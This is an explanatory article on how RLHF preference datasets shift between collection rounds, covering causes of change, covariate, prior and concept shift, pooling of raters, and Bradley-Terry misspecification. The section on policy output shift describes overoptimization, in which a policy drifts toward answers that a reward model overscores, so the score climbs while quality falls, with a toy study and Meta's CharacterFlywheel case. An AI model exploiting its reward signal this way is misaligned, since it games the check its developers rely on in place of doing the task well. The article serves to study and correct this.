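# Why human preference datasets change over time, and which remedy each cause calls for

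## How preference data is collected and what can change between rounds

A human preference dataset records people's judgments about which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Companies that build AI assistants use these datasets in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a language model's answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to write answers that the second model scores highly. Collection can go on for months or years, and the judgments shift during that time because raters leave and others replace them, companies rewrite the instructions, tastes change, and the answers being compared come from newer models. How a developer should respond to a shift depends on its cause, because the same change in the numbers can be a reason to discard old judgments or to keep them.

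### From a prompt to a score

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers and a rater's judgment between them. A rater is anyone whose judgment enters the dataset, whether a paid worker or a user. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models at OpenAI to summarize Reddit posts, and the company published the comparisons. The documentation of that release, OpenAI's *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), includes a sample record whose prompt is a post by someone asking about Dutch law after a car accident. The person who wrote the post also wrote one of the summaries, and a model the researchers had already trained on human feedback wrote the other. The rater read both summaries before seeing the post and noted what each seemed to mean. The rater's note on the human-written summary reads "Unclear what happened," but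 the rater still chose that summary.

Raters usually work from written guidelines. Those of Stiennon and colleagues listed six qualities of a good summary in descending order of weight, with essence first and concision fifth. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) contrasts Anthropic, which mostly let its workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, with DeepMind, which asked whether an answer broke specific rules such as a ban on financial advice. The paper treats both as versions of one approach, in which raters supply evidence. The 3,603 raters for the Community Alignment dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), were told to rely solely on their own opinion. One person could correctly label the same pair differently under each of these guidelines.

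The label then goes to the reward model, a model that gives each answer a score. Scores connect to choices through the Bradley-Terry model, the assumption that the chance of preferring one answer is a logistic function of the difference between two scores:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ and $y'$ are the answers, and $r$ is the scoring function. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores one point higher than the other wins 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher wins 88% of the time.

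Training adjusts the reward model's parameters $\theta$ to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $D$ is the dataset, $y_w$ the answer that the rater chose and $y_l$ the one the rater passed over. For the car accident pair, a training step pushes the score of the human-written summary up relative to the score of its rival. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the same loss to general-purpose assistants. They hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine answers at a time, so that a ranking of nine answers yielded 36 pairs. Once the reward model is ready, developers freeze it and train the policy, the language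 model whose answers the raters judged, to score well on it.

### One scoring function for every label

The Bradley-Terry formula contains a single function $r$, with no term for who judged, when, or under which instructions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes the usual interpretation, in which each answer has some fixed probability of beating another and disagreement among raters is noise around that probability. The loss makes the same assumption, because its expectation over $D$ treats every label as a draw from one process and fits one set of parameters to all of them. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) describes a single reward model trained on aggregated data as the norm in most existing pipelines, although people's preferences differ and change.

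Suppose the assumption fails, and 70% of raters in one round prefer a long answer to a short one but only 40% do in the next. A reward model fitted only to the first round would score the long answer 0.85 points higher than the short one, the natural logarithm of 0.7/0.3. One fitted only to the second would score it 0.41 points lower. If the developer pools equal numbers of labels from both rounds, 55% favor the long answer and the fitted model scores it 0.20 points higher, which matches neither round.

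Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, writing about raters under stress, point out that deviations average out if they are independent and centered on a stable target, but that a persistent shift in one direction remains however much data is collected. Such a shift is also hard to see in the raw labels, because raters often disagree even under good conditions. Stiennon and colleagues found that their raters agreed with each other 72% of the time in the training data, and Ouyang and colleagues found 73% agreement among theirs.

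Comparing raw scores from different rounds' reward models can also be misleading. Adding a constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary and the developer has to set it. Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written summaries had an average score of zero. If a raw score rises from one reward model to another, the increase may reflect only a different zero point.

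### Why collection runs in rounds

A reward model is reliable only for answers that resemble the ones in its training data. After enough training, the policy's answers no longer resemble the ones raters compared. Developers then sample answers from the improved policy, have raters judge them, and retrain the reward model. Each batch of data collection, usually tied to one version of the model, is called a round.

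*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's handbook on the method, describes commercial data collection. The buyer and data vendor agree on detailed instructions, and the vendor then delivers weekly batches, typically over six weeks. The early weeks are for calibration, and buyers expect to discard more of those batches than of the later ones. Data from the start and end of a single short contract can therefore differ in quality even if people's preferences don't change.

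Old and new labels usually end up in the same pool. Stiennon and colleagues trained each reward model on every label they had so far. They trained the first on 10,790 comparisons, all involving the earliest supervised model, and the last on about 64,700, a sixth of which were those original comparisons. They had no systematic plan for the mix and sampled from whichever policies seemed best at the time.

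Meta's Llama 3 went through six rounds, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). In each round, the developers trained the reward model on all the preference data available at that point. They used only the latest batches for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without using a reward model. They also made the prompts harder as the model improved, so both the prompts and the responses changed between rounds.

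### Six causes of change

If a restaurant asks its diners every month which of two dishes they prefer, the results can change for the same six reasons that a preference dataset can.

- *Policy output shift* is a change in the answers that raters see, with the raters' standards unchanged. The kitchen doubles its portions, and diners who used to pick the bigger plate start to pick the smaller one.
- *Rater turnover* is a change in who supplies the judgments. The building site across the road closes, and office workers take the builders' tables.
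- *Within-rater drift* is a change in how the same rater judges the same material. A regular who loved the rich sauce in January cannot face it by June.
- *Guideline revision* is a change in the written instructions that raters apply. The card that asked which dish the diner enjoyed more now asks which was better value.
- *Exogenous value drift* is change in people's values or tastes that would have happened without the models. Diners all over the country start eating less meat, for reasons that have nothing to do with this restaurant.
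- *Model-induced preference change* is change in people's preferences that comes from their exposure to earlier models. After a year of the chef's chillies, the diners find milder food bland.

These causes explain why the data changed, while the statistical terms covariate, prior and concept shift describe which part of it changed. Existing accounts often merge several causes. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, used "labeler drift" to cover both turnover and within-rater drift, since they worried that criteria might shift as new raters joined and existing raters gained experience. To monitor this, they included comparisons between their supervised baseline and the human-written summaries in most batches, and found that the share preferring one over the other stayed roughly constant. Drift is therefore not inevitable when raters are closely supervised and the task is narrow. It is less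 clear whether drift is common elsewhere. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an earlier version of Lambert's book, lists the effect of repetitive labeling on a rater's own preferences among the open questions.

Changes to rating guidelines can be easy to miss. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked raters whether an answer was potentially harmful, then dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. They also told raters to put helpfulness first when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Anyone who pooled the two sets of judgments would mistake this change in instructions for a change in the raters' values.

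Some apparent shifts come from changes in how the data is collected or sorted. LMArena (2025), which runs a public website where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models, saw the share of prompts in its instruction-following category drop, mainly because it had switched to a stricter language model for sorting prompts into categories. It had also launched a new interface that let users continue a conversation after voting, with two newly chosen models continuing from the winning answer. Google's Gemini models did worse in these later votes and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better, so the redesign alone was enough to change the rankings.

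### One shift, six responses

Raters might choose the longer answer in 60% of pairs in one round and in 45% of pairs in the next. Output length does change in practice. For example, Stiennon and colleagues' models learned to write longer summaries during training.

If the new policy writes much longer answers, raters may start preferring the shorter answer in each pair without having changed their standard. For example, they may have preferred 200 words to 100 in the old round and 400 to 800 in the new one. Both rounds are then correct about the answers they cover, and the developer should keep both, because without the old round the reward model would have little evidence that an answer can also be too short. If the developer instead told raters between rounds to penalize padding, the old labels reflect a standard that no longer applies. The developer should then relabel the old pairs (collect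 a new judgment for each) or retire them (remove them from the dataset).

Rater turnover calls for neither remedy. If a new group of raters prefers brevity, no label in either round is mistaken, and the developer has to decide how much weight to give each group's taste. If the same raters have changed, the remedy depends on how they changed. Experienced raters who have learned to spot padding give better labels than they used to, which is a reason to redo the old ones. Tired raters who no longer read long answers to the end give worse labels, so the developer has reason to doubt the new round instead.

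If the public has come to want shorter answers, recent labels describe today's users better and should count for more. The decision is harder if people want shorter answers because years of long-winded assistants have made them impatient. The new labels are sincere, but a developer who follows them lets the earlier models' behavior help set the target for the next one. The developer may reasonably want to ask whether users endorse the change before training on it.

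Always retiring the old round of data would be right in two or three of these situations and harmful in the rest. Textbooks have begun to distinguish some of the causes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits to address annotator drift. For unusual outputs from the policy, it recommends iterative data collection and adversarial prompts.

### What public datasets record

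To tell the causes apart, an analyst needs at least four facts about every label: who gave it, when, under which version of the guidelines, and which model versions generated the answers. Rater identities help distinguish turnover from changes in how individual raters judge. Dates let the analyst compare the labels with outside evidence from the same period, such as opinion surveys. Guideline versions show whether an abrupt change in the data coincides with new instructions. When the answers change between rounds, model versions let the analyst compare labels for answers from the same models.

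Public releases include different amounts of information about how the data was collected. LMSYS (2023), the research group that started the voting site now called Arena, published 33,000 conversations from the site's first months. Two years later the site, by then named LMArena, published a release four times as large but included less of this information.

| Release | Rater | Date | Guideline version | Model |
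|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 64,832 comparisons | Worker ID | Batch number only | None | Policy name |
| LMSYS, 33,000 conversations | Anonymized user ID | Timestamp | None | Both model names |
| LMArena, 140,000 conversations | Session ID only | None among the key fields | None | Both models |

None of these datasets records which version of the guidelines each label was made under. Some projects publish their instructions, as Community Alignment did word for word, but an analyst cannot tell from a single text in an appendix which labels came before a revision and which came after.

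Missing rater identities are often a deliberate choice. The French government's voting site compar:IA had gathered more than 250,000 votes by February 2026 without requiring anyone to open an account. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) explain in *compar:IA* that this makes it easier to take part and limits the personal data they hold. But the site keeps only short-term session identifiers, so nobody can follow a voter from one month to the next.

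PRISM is a partial exception. A statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), reports that it covers 1,500 participants in 75 countries and 21 language models, and includes each participant's demographics. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, chose PRISM and PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, because both contain similar prompts rated by the same person. They note that more widely used datasets lack the repeated items or the temporal metadata for such checks. The companies that train the leading assistants may well have better records, but outsiders cannot inspect them. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released all their human preference data along with their collection methods.

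Even a dataset that records the raters, guidelines, models and dates may not distinguish exogenous value drift from model-induced preference change. In both cases, the same raters, with the same guidelines and models, can choose differently at a later date. Separating the two causes requires some record of what each rater had seen and used beforehand, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk find that these exposure histories are usually unavailable.

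## Covariate, prior and concept shift in preference labels

A preference dataset can be written as a product of five probabilities, one each for the prompt, the answers, the rater, the guidelines and the rater's choice. This shows which part each of the six causes of change affects.

Let $x$ be the prompt, $y$ and $y'$ the answers, $i$ the rater, $g$ the version of the guidelines and $c$ the rater's choice. The probability of drawing a particular record at time $t$ is

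$$p_t(x,y,y',i,g,c) = p_t(x)\;p_t(y,y'\mid x)\;p_t(i)\;p_t(g)\;p_t(c\mid x,y,y',i,g)$$

The last factor is the label rule, the probability that a given rater makes a given choice when comparing a given pair under given instructions. The product has this simple form only if the developer assigns raters and guidelines independently of the prompt. On a public voting site, users write their own prompts, so $p_t(x)$ becomes $p_t(x\mid i)$.

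Policy output shift changes $p_t(y,y'\mid x)$, the answers that raters see for a given prompt. Rater turnover changes $p_t(i)$, and guideline revision changes $p_t(g)$. Within-rater drift, exogenous value drift and model-induced preference change all change the label rule, so the factorization alone can't separate them. The six causes don't cover changes in the prompt factor $p_t(x)$, which also occur, as when Llama 3's developers made their prompts harder.

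Recording more variables would move some of these causes to a different factor. Suppose a rater's judgments depend in a stable way on tenure (how long the rater has been doing the task). If the dataset records tenure, raters' growing experience appears as a change in how much tenure they have, and the label rule, which now takes tenure as an input, stays the same. Whether the label rule has changed therefore depends partly on which variables the dataset records.

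### Three types of shift

Machine learning researchers had names for such changes long before preference datasets existed, but they used them inconsistently. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) tried to standardize the terms in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*. They define dataset shift as any difference between the joint distributions of inputs and labels in the training and test data. They then divide problems by whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input. In credit card fraud detection, the customer's behavior (the input) determines whether there is fraud (the label). In medical diagnosis, the disease (the label) causes the symptoms (the input). They define the types of shift as follows, where $z$ is the input and $c$ is the label.

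- *Covariate shift* occurs where inputs determine labels. The distribution $p(z)$ changes and $p(c\mid z)$ stays the same.
- *Prior shift*, in full "prior probability shift", occurs where labels determine inputs. The label frequencies $p(c)$ change and $p(z\mid c)$ stays the same.
- *Concept shift* is a change in $p(c\mid z)$ with $p(z)$ unchanged, where inputs determine labels. Where labels determine inputs, it is a change in $p(z\mid c)$ with $p(c)$ unchanged.

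Even covariate shift had contradictory definitions. Moreno-Torres and colleagues settled on one in which $p(c\mid z)$ stays fixed, but they quote another, from an earlier paper co-written by one of them, in which $p(c\mid z)$ changes over time.

Authors still disagree about what concept shift means. *Shift Happens* (Heiser, Allikivi and Kull, 2021) requires both $p(c\mid z)$ and $p(z\mid c)$ to change while the overall distribution of either inputs or labels stays fixed. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) counts any change in $p(c\mid z)$, whether or not the inputs also change. The textbook section *Environment and Distribution Shift* ties the term to changes in the definitions of the labels, which is closest to guideline revision. Webb, Lee and colleagues use it whenever a model learned from one distribution has to work on data from another, which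 covers every kind of shift. Chen and Xia's usage is the most practical for preference data, because the answers being compared change in almost every round and a definition that requires unchanged inputs would hardly ever apply.

Raters read the answers and then choose, so in preference data the inputs determine the label. Imagine that raters choose the longer answer in 70% of pairs where it has fewer than 300 words, and in 40% of pairs where it has more. If 80% of the pairs in one round are of the under-300 kind, the longer answer wins 64% of the time overall. If a wordier policy then reduces their share to 20%, the longer answer wins only 46% of the time. This is covariate shift, because raters treat each kind of pair as they did before. Concept shift could produce the same 46% if the mix stayed at 80% but raters liked length less, so that the two rates fell to 50% and 30%. The overall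 win rate drops equally in both cases, but an analyst can tell them apart by comparing win rates within each length group.

Sorting works only if both rounds contain pairs of each kind. If the new policy never writes fewer than 300 words, the new labels can't show how raters now judge short answers. The problem is worse with raw text, because hardly any pair appears in two rounds. Chen and Xia show that the usual measure of concept shift has no definite value when the new inputs fall outside the range of the old ones, because the old data can't determine what the old label rule was there. Their alternative matches old inputs with nearby new ones and compares their labels. But the matched inputs still differ from each other, so the measure can be above zero even when the label rule hasn't changed. Anchor items, which raters judge again in later rounds, avoid this problem because the input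 is identical each time.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues say little about shifts in which $p(z)$ and $p(c\mid z)$ change together, which they considered rarer than the other types and, in 2012, impossible to solve. A round with both a new policy and raters with new standards produces this kind of shift. It should be easier to handle in preference data than in the problems they had in mind, because each new round comes with labels.

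### Why prior shift almost disappears in pairs

In ordinary classification, an analyst can look for prior shift by counting labels. With preference pairs the count is usually uninformative. Suppose the label records whether the answer displayed first won, and the developer randomizes which answer that is. If raters choose $y$ over $y'$ with probability $p$, then

$$P(\text{first answer wins}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,p + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

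The $p$ cancels, so each side wins half the time regardless of who the raters are or what they prefer. The count would be the same even if every rater's preferences reversed. Storing each comparison as a prompt, a winner and a loser, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar do in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), doesn't help either, because the winner then comes first in every record and the label never varies.

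The calculation assumes that display order has no effect on the choice. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) states this assumption explicitly. Suppose raters choose $y$ 64% of the time when it comes first but only 56% of the time when it comes second. The first position then wins 54% of the time, the average of 64% and 44%. If that figure changes between rounds, position bias has changed, perhaps because raters are reading less carefully, but the figure doesn't show which answers they like.

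A developer can still measure how often the longer answer wins, and that rate does vary. But length is a property of the inputs, so the rate reflects how judgments relate to length, and either covariate or concept shift can change it.

Prior shift can show up where raters have more than two options. Some rating forms let them declare a tie, reject both answers as bad or say how strongly they prefer the winner. Randomizing the order of the answers makes "first is much better" as common as "second is much better", but how often raters use the strong grades or call a tie can still change.

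Suppose the share of ties doubles from 20% to 40%, while the pairs that raters call ties look the same as before, and so do the pairs they decide. Heiser and colleagues give the standard correction for this situation, which follows from Bayes' theorem:

$$p_{\text{new}}(c\mid z) = \frac{p_{\text{old}}(c\mid z)\;p_{\text{new}}(c)/p_{\text{old}}(c)}{\sum_{c'} p_{\text{old}}(c'\mid z)\;p_{\text{new}}(c')/p_{\text{old}}(c')}$$

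For example, a pair might have 50% of its old judgments for answer A, 30% for answer B and 20% for a tie. Across the dataset, ties have risen from 20% to 40% and wins for each side have fallen from 40% to 30%, so the formula multiplies the tie figure by 2 and the other two by 0.75. The new prediction is 37.5% for A, 22.5% for B and 40% for a tie. Among raters who pick a winner, A still beats B by five to three. A reward model trained only on judgments that aren't ties would therefore give the two answers the same score gap as before, about 0.51 points.

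If the developer instead counts a tie as half a win for each side, A's share falls from 60% to 57.5% and the score gap shrinks from 0.41 to 0.30. Siththaranjan and colleagues' formal model splits the win the same way when a rater values two answers equally.

Strictly, the definition by Moreno-Torres and colleagues excludes even this case, since a tie doesn't cause two answers to be alike. Raters who become less decisive have changed their label rule, and the prior-shift formula is only a convenient description of that change. The formula becomes inaccurate if the extra ties occur mainly in one kind of pair, such as answers to coding questions.

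### How pooling turns turnover into concept shift

To find what a reward model can learn without the rater as an input, sum the joint distribution over raters. If $w_{i,t}$ is rater $i$'s share of the labels in round $t$, and $p_i$ is that rater's own probability of preferring $y$, then

$$P_t(y\succ y'\mid x) = \sum_i w_{i,t}\;p_i(y\succ y'\mid x)$$

Here $p_i$ has no time index, because in this derivation nobody changes their mind. The pooled probability still changes from one round to the next whenever the shares do:

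$$P_2(y\succ y'\mid x) - P_1(y\succ y'\mid x) = \sum_i \big(w_{i,2}-w_{i,1}\big)\,p_i(y\succ y'\mid x)$$

The difference is zero only if the raters whose share of the labels grew and those whose share shrank judge the pair alike on average. Suppose one group of raters prefers the long answer 80% of the time and another group 30% of the time. If the first group supplies 80% of the labels in one round and 20% in the next, support for the long answer falls from 70% to 40%. Someone who sees only prompts, answers and choices would conclude that the label rule had changed, and this is concept shift by definition because $p(c\mid x,y,y')$ has changed. If the data also identify the rater, it is covariate shift, because only the mix of raters has changed.

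*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) use the same average, which they describe as the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers one answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues generalize it to any "hidden context", their term for anything that influences a judgment but isn't an input to the reward model. The rater's identity, the date and the labeling objective are all examples. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, for instance, raters judged some comparisons on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. If a later batch contained a larger share of harmlessness comparisons, refusals would probably win more often overall, even though the raters in both tasks had kept the same standards.

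The effect also occurs outside preference data. Tasche (2022) proves in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* that covariate shift may stop being covariate shift when an analyst drops some of the inputs. It is guaranteed to remain covariate shift only if the remaining inputs predict the label as well as the full set did. For preference pairs, the rater's identity would have to add nothing to the prediction once the prompt and answers are known. That would be true if all raters had the same probability of choosing each answer, but they don't. Prior shift always remains prior shift when inputs are dropped.

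| Cause | What changes | Type if rater and guideline are inputs | Type if only prompt and answers are inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy output shift | Answers given the prompt | Covariate | Covariate |
| Rater turnover | Mix of raters | Covariate | Concept, if the groups judge differently |
| Guideline revision | Guideline version | Covariate | Concept, if the versions favor different answers |
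| Within-rater drift | Label rule | Concept | Concept |
| Exogenous value drift | Label rule | Concept | Concept |
| Model-induced preference change | Label rule | Concept | Concept |

Classifying a guideline change as covariate shift, as the table does, helps less than it seems to. When every rater switches to the new guidelines on the same day, none of the old labels show how anyone would have judged under them, so Chen and Xia's problem of non-overlapping inputs applies in full. The same is true if all the raters are replaced at once.

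Majority voting can exaggerate an apparent shift. According to *Diverging Preferences* (2024), developers who collect several judgments of each pair usually keep only the majority's choice. If three raters are drawn independently from the pool and each prefers an answer with probability $p$, the majority prefers it with probability $3p^2-2p^3$. The fall from 70% to 40% in the example would become a fall from 78% to 35%.

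Anonymous labels can also hide how divided the raters are. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) use a case in which half the raters choose an answer with probability $\tfrac{2}{3}+\tau$ and the other half with probability $\tfrac{2}{3}-\tau$. The pooled rate is two thirds for any $\tau$, so both groups could choose the answer at the same rate, or one could choose it 97% of the time and the other 37%. A second, independent judgment of the same pair by each rater would distinguish these cases. The chance that a rater chooses the answer both times is $\tfrac{4}{9}+\tau^2$, which is 44% if the groups' rates are equal and 53% if they are 97% and 37%.

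Few datasets contain such repeats. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, note that 90,000 users cast the 240,000 votes in the January 2024 data from the site now called Arena, fewer than three each on average. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that pairwise labels from mixed raters don't identify the types of rater behind them, and that identifying those types requires rankings of three or more answers.

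### A mixture of raters doesn't fit one scoring function

Pooling causes a second problem. Even if every rater follows the Bradley-Terry model, the pool generally doesn't. For example, a medical question might have three answers, the first plain, the second with sources, and the third with both sources and an example. Half the raters care only about sources and score the answers 0, 4 and 4. The other half care only about examples and score them 0, 0 and 4. In the pool, the second answer beats the first 74% of the time, and the third beats the second equally often.

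Score gaps add up under the Bradley-Terry model. A 74% win rate corresponds to a gap of 1.05 points, so two such gaps should put the third answer 2.10 points ahead of the first, with a win rate of 89%. It actually wins 98% of the time because both groups strongly prefer it, and no single set of scores reproduces all three win rates. Shirali and colleagues prove the general point with a cycle of three answers. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first must equal the chance of the same cycle in reverse. In a mixture, the two chances usually differ.

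The fitted scores are then a compromise that depends on which pairs the raters happened to compare. Pukdee and colleagues separate the preferences themselves from how often each pair comes up, and show that training finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true preferences, with each pair weighted by its frequency. If the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model is flexible enough, these weights make no difference in the limit of unlimited data. Otherwise, a change in how often each pair is compared can move the scores even if the preferences stay the same.

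Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally large groups of raters and three answers. One group scores the answers 6, 1 and 4, and the other scores them 3, 9 and 4. When the third answer makes up 2% of the sampled answers, direct preference optimization ranks the second answer above the first. At 4%, the order reverses, even though the raters' tastes and the mix of raters are unchanged, and more data would not prevent the reversal. A developer who compared reward models from two rounds could therefore mistake a change in the sampled answers for a change in preferences. This is a reason to compare raw win rates on identical pairs before comparing scores.

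A pooled win rate also doesn't measure average satisfaction. Aiyer and Shao note that the two can favor different answers, because the logistic function compresses large differences. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, 90% of raters slightly prefer an answer that the other 10% find offensive. The answer wins 56% of comparisons although its average score is lower than its rival's. If the offended group grew to 20%, the win rate would fall just below half and the pooled ranking would reverse, again without any rater changing their mind.

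### When the data fit two explanations

A developer may want to predict how raters would judge a new policy's answers before paying for any labels. At that point, covariate shift and prior shift can both fit everything the developer has observed. Tasche (2023) explains in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* that if only the inputs of the new data are visible, any two accounts that imply the same distribution of inputs are indistinguishable, even if they imply different labels.

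Suppose half the pairs in the old round had near-identical answers. Raters called a tie in 60% of those pairs and in 20% of the rest, for an overall tie rate of 40%. In the new round, 60% of the pairs are near-identical, and none of the new pairs has been labeled yet. Under covariate shift, each kind of pair keeps its old tie rate, so the overall rate will be 44%. Under prior shift, near-identical pairs still make up three quarters of ties and a third of decided comparisons, as they did in the old round. The overall tie rate would then have to be 64% for near-identical pairs to make up 60% of the total. Tasche (2022) remarks in *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* that estimates under the two assumptions tend to differ conspicuously.

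Choosing between covariate and prior shift requires an assumption about causes. Because raters respond to the answers they read, covariate shift is the natural starting point for preference pairs. Both assumptions can hold when the input fully determines the label, but human preferences are rarely so predictable. Factorizable joint shift is a broader category that includes both. It allows the probability of each combination of input and label to change by one factor for the input times another for the label. Tasche shows that unlabeled data can't identify this kind of shift either, so it still requires an assumption.

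A modest sample of new labels would show whether covariate shift or prior shift is closer to what happened. In the example, covariate shift implies that raters will still call a tie in 60% of the near-identical pairs, while prior shift implies 80%. The comparison works only for a description of the pairs as coarse as "near-identical or not", and only if the same kinds of raters labeled both rounds. If the tie rate came out at 70%, the developer would not know whether the raters had changed, their standards had changed, or the near-identical pairs now differed in a way the description misses.

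### The form of a shift doesn't determine the remedy

Moreno-Torres and colleagues treat biased sampling and changing environments as causes of shift, not as types of shift. Their goal was to keep a classifier working on new data, and the statistical form of a shift often suggests how to do that. Under covariate shift, for example, an analyst can weight each old record by $p_{\text{new}}(z)/p_{\text{old}}(z)$ so that the old data resembles the new.

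This makes sense when the new inputs are a new policy's answers, because the reward model will have to score those answers. When the raters have changed and the dataset identifies them, the same formula would reweight the old labels to match the latest mix of raters. That might be an improvement if the new raters are more like the assistant's users. But if the raters changed because the vendor opened an office in a cheaper city, the developer has no reason to change the assistant's style to suit them.

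Concept shift also doesn't identify a cause, since raters can produce it by becoming more skilled or more tired. Its definition treats the test data as the standard that the training data should match. A second round of preference collection isn't necessarily a better standard than the first, because both are samples of judgments, and either could be further from what the assistant's users want.

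## Changes in the answers being rated

Policy output shift occurs in every round because developers train the policy to change its answers. The shift can make a reward model less accurate even when no rater has changed their mind. It can also change the labels in ways that look like a change in the raters.

### How the policy outruns its reward model

During reinforcement learning, the policy moves away from the starting policy, which wrote the labeled answers, and produces more answers of kinds that were rare or absent among the labeled pairs. The reward model's scores for these answers are little better than guesses. Some scores are too high, and training pushes the policy toward the answers that receive them. The score keeps rising while the answers stop improving or get worse, which researchers call overoptimization.

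Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show this in a toy problem where each "answer" is a point in a square and a fixed, bumpy function gives its true quality. They fitted a tiny neural network to comparisons of points from the starting policy. The network ranked those points well, but its accuracy dropped quickly as the policy's points moved, and their true quality rose at first and then declined. Because the function was fixed, the decline came entirely from the movement of the points.

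Meta ran into the same problem in a product. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. On prompts from users, the reward model rated version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for earlier successful versions. On prompts from internal testing, the figure was only 43.7%. In a trial with users, version 12 reduced the depth of engagement (how much active users used the product) by 2.9%. The team concluded that it had optimized too hard against the reward model, and it now tries to keep such win rates below 65%.

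Developers usually slow the process by subtracting a penalty from the score when the policy moves away from its starting point. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

A judge model's accuracy doesn't always fall when the answers change. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a policy using a judge model's estimate of the probability that an answer was correct as the reward. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 training steps, even as its answers changed. Those answers had an answer key, however, and it's unclear whether a judge of human preferences would stay as accurate.

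### When new answers change the best fit

New answers don't bias the estimate if the reward model is correctly specified (it can represent the raters' true preferences) and the old pairs cover the kinds of answers the new policy writes. The expected loss on any pair is lowest when the model predicts the true probability of each choice, so a model that can do this for every pair minimizes the loss on all of them, however often each one appears. Fitting a misspecified model, such as a single scoring function for a mixture of raters, means trading accuracy on some pairs for accuracy on others, so the best fit depends on which pairs are common.

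For example, raters' true scores for answers of 200, 400 and 800 words might be 0, 1 and 0, so that the 400-word answer beats either of the others 73% of the time. A crude reward model might only add a fixed amount $a$ to the score each time the length doubles. If the old policy's pairs all compare 200 words with 400, the best fit is $a=1$. If the new policy's pairs all compare 400 words with 800, the best fit is $a=-1$. A model fitted to the old pairs would give the 800-word answer a 73% chance of beating the 400-word one, when the true chance is 27%. More labels for the old pairs would not correct this error, because the best fit to those pairs would still be $a=1$.

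A reward model with a separate score for each length would recover the pattern 0, 1, 0 from any mix that included both comparisons. But if it were trained only on comparisons between 200-word and 400-word answers, it would have no basis for scoring the 800-word answer.

Ackermann and colleagues assume that real reward models are misspecified, like the crude one. Let $\theta^\circ$ be the parameters with the lowest expected loss on pairs from the starting policy $\pi^1$, and $\theta^*$ those with the lowest expected loss on pairs from the current policy $\pi^i$. It follows from the definition of $\theta^*$ that

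$$\mathcal{L}^{\pi^i}(\theta^\circ)\;\ge\;\mathcal{L}^{\pi^i}(\theta^*)$$

The two sides are typically equal only before the first policy update. Extra labels on the old pairs bring the estimate closer to $\theta^\circ$, which is the wrong target, and the policy then learns to do well under the wrong scores. Ackermann and colleagues conclude that standard RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited labels and training.

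The inequality doesn't show how large the loss is. A reward model with billions of parameters may be close to correctly specified for most answers, in which case poor coverage would be the more serious problem.

### Llama 2's growing share of close calls

Changes in a model's answers also affect the labels that raters give. When Meta trained Llama 2 in 2023, raters made about 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. They marked each winning answer as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better", or "negligibly better or unsure". Over the 14 batches, the share marked "negligibly better or unsure" grew strongly, while the share marked "significantly better" shrank.

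Meta's developers attributed this to the improving policy, which is plausible under the Bradley-Terry model. If two early answers score 0 and 2, the better one wins 88% of the time, but if a later policy's answers score 4 and 4.2, the better one wins only 55% of the time. The scoring function is the same in both cases, and raters who apply it consistently should call the second pair close.

The growth in weak preferences is therefore no evidence that raters' values had changed, since raters with constant values would also express more weak preferences as both answers improved. The raters may still have changed. Meta added raters as collection went on and asked them to write harder prompts, and less careful raters might also have chosen "unsure" more often.

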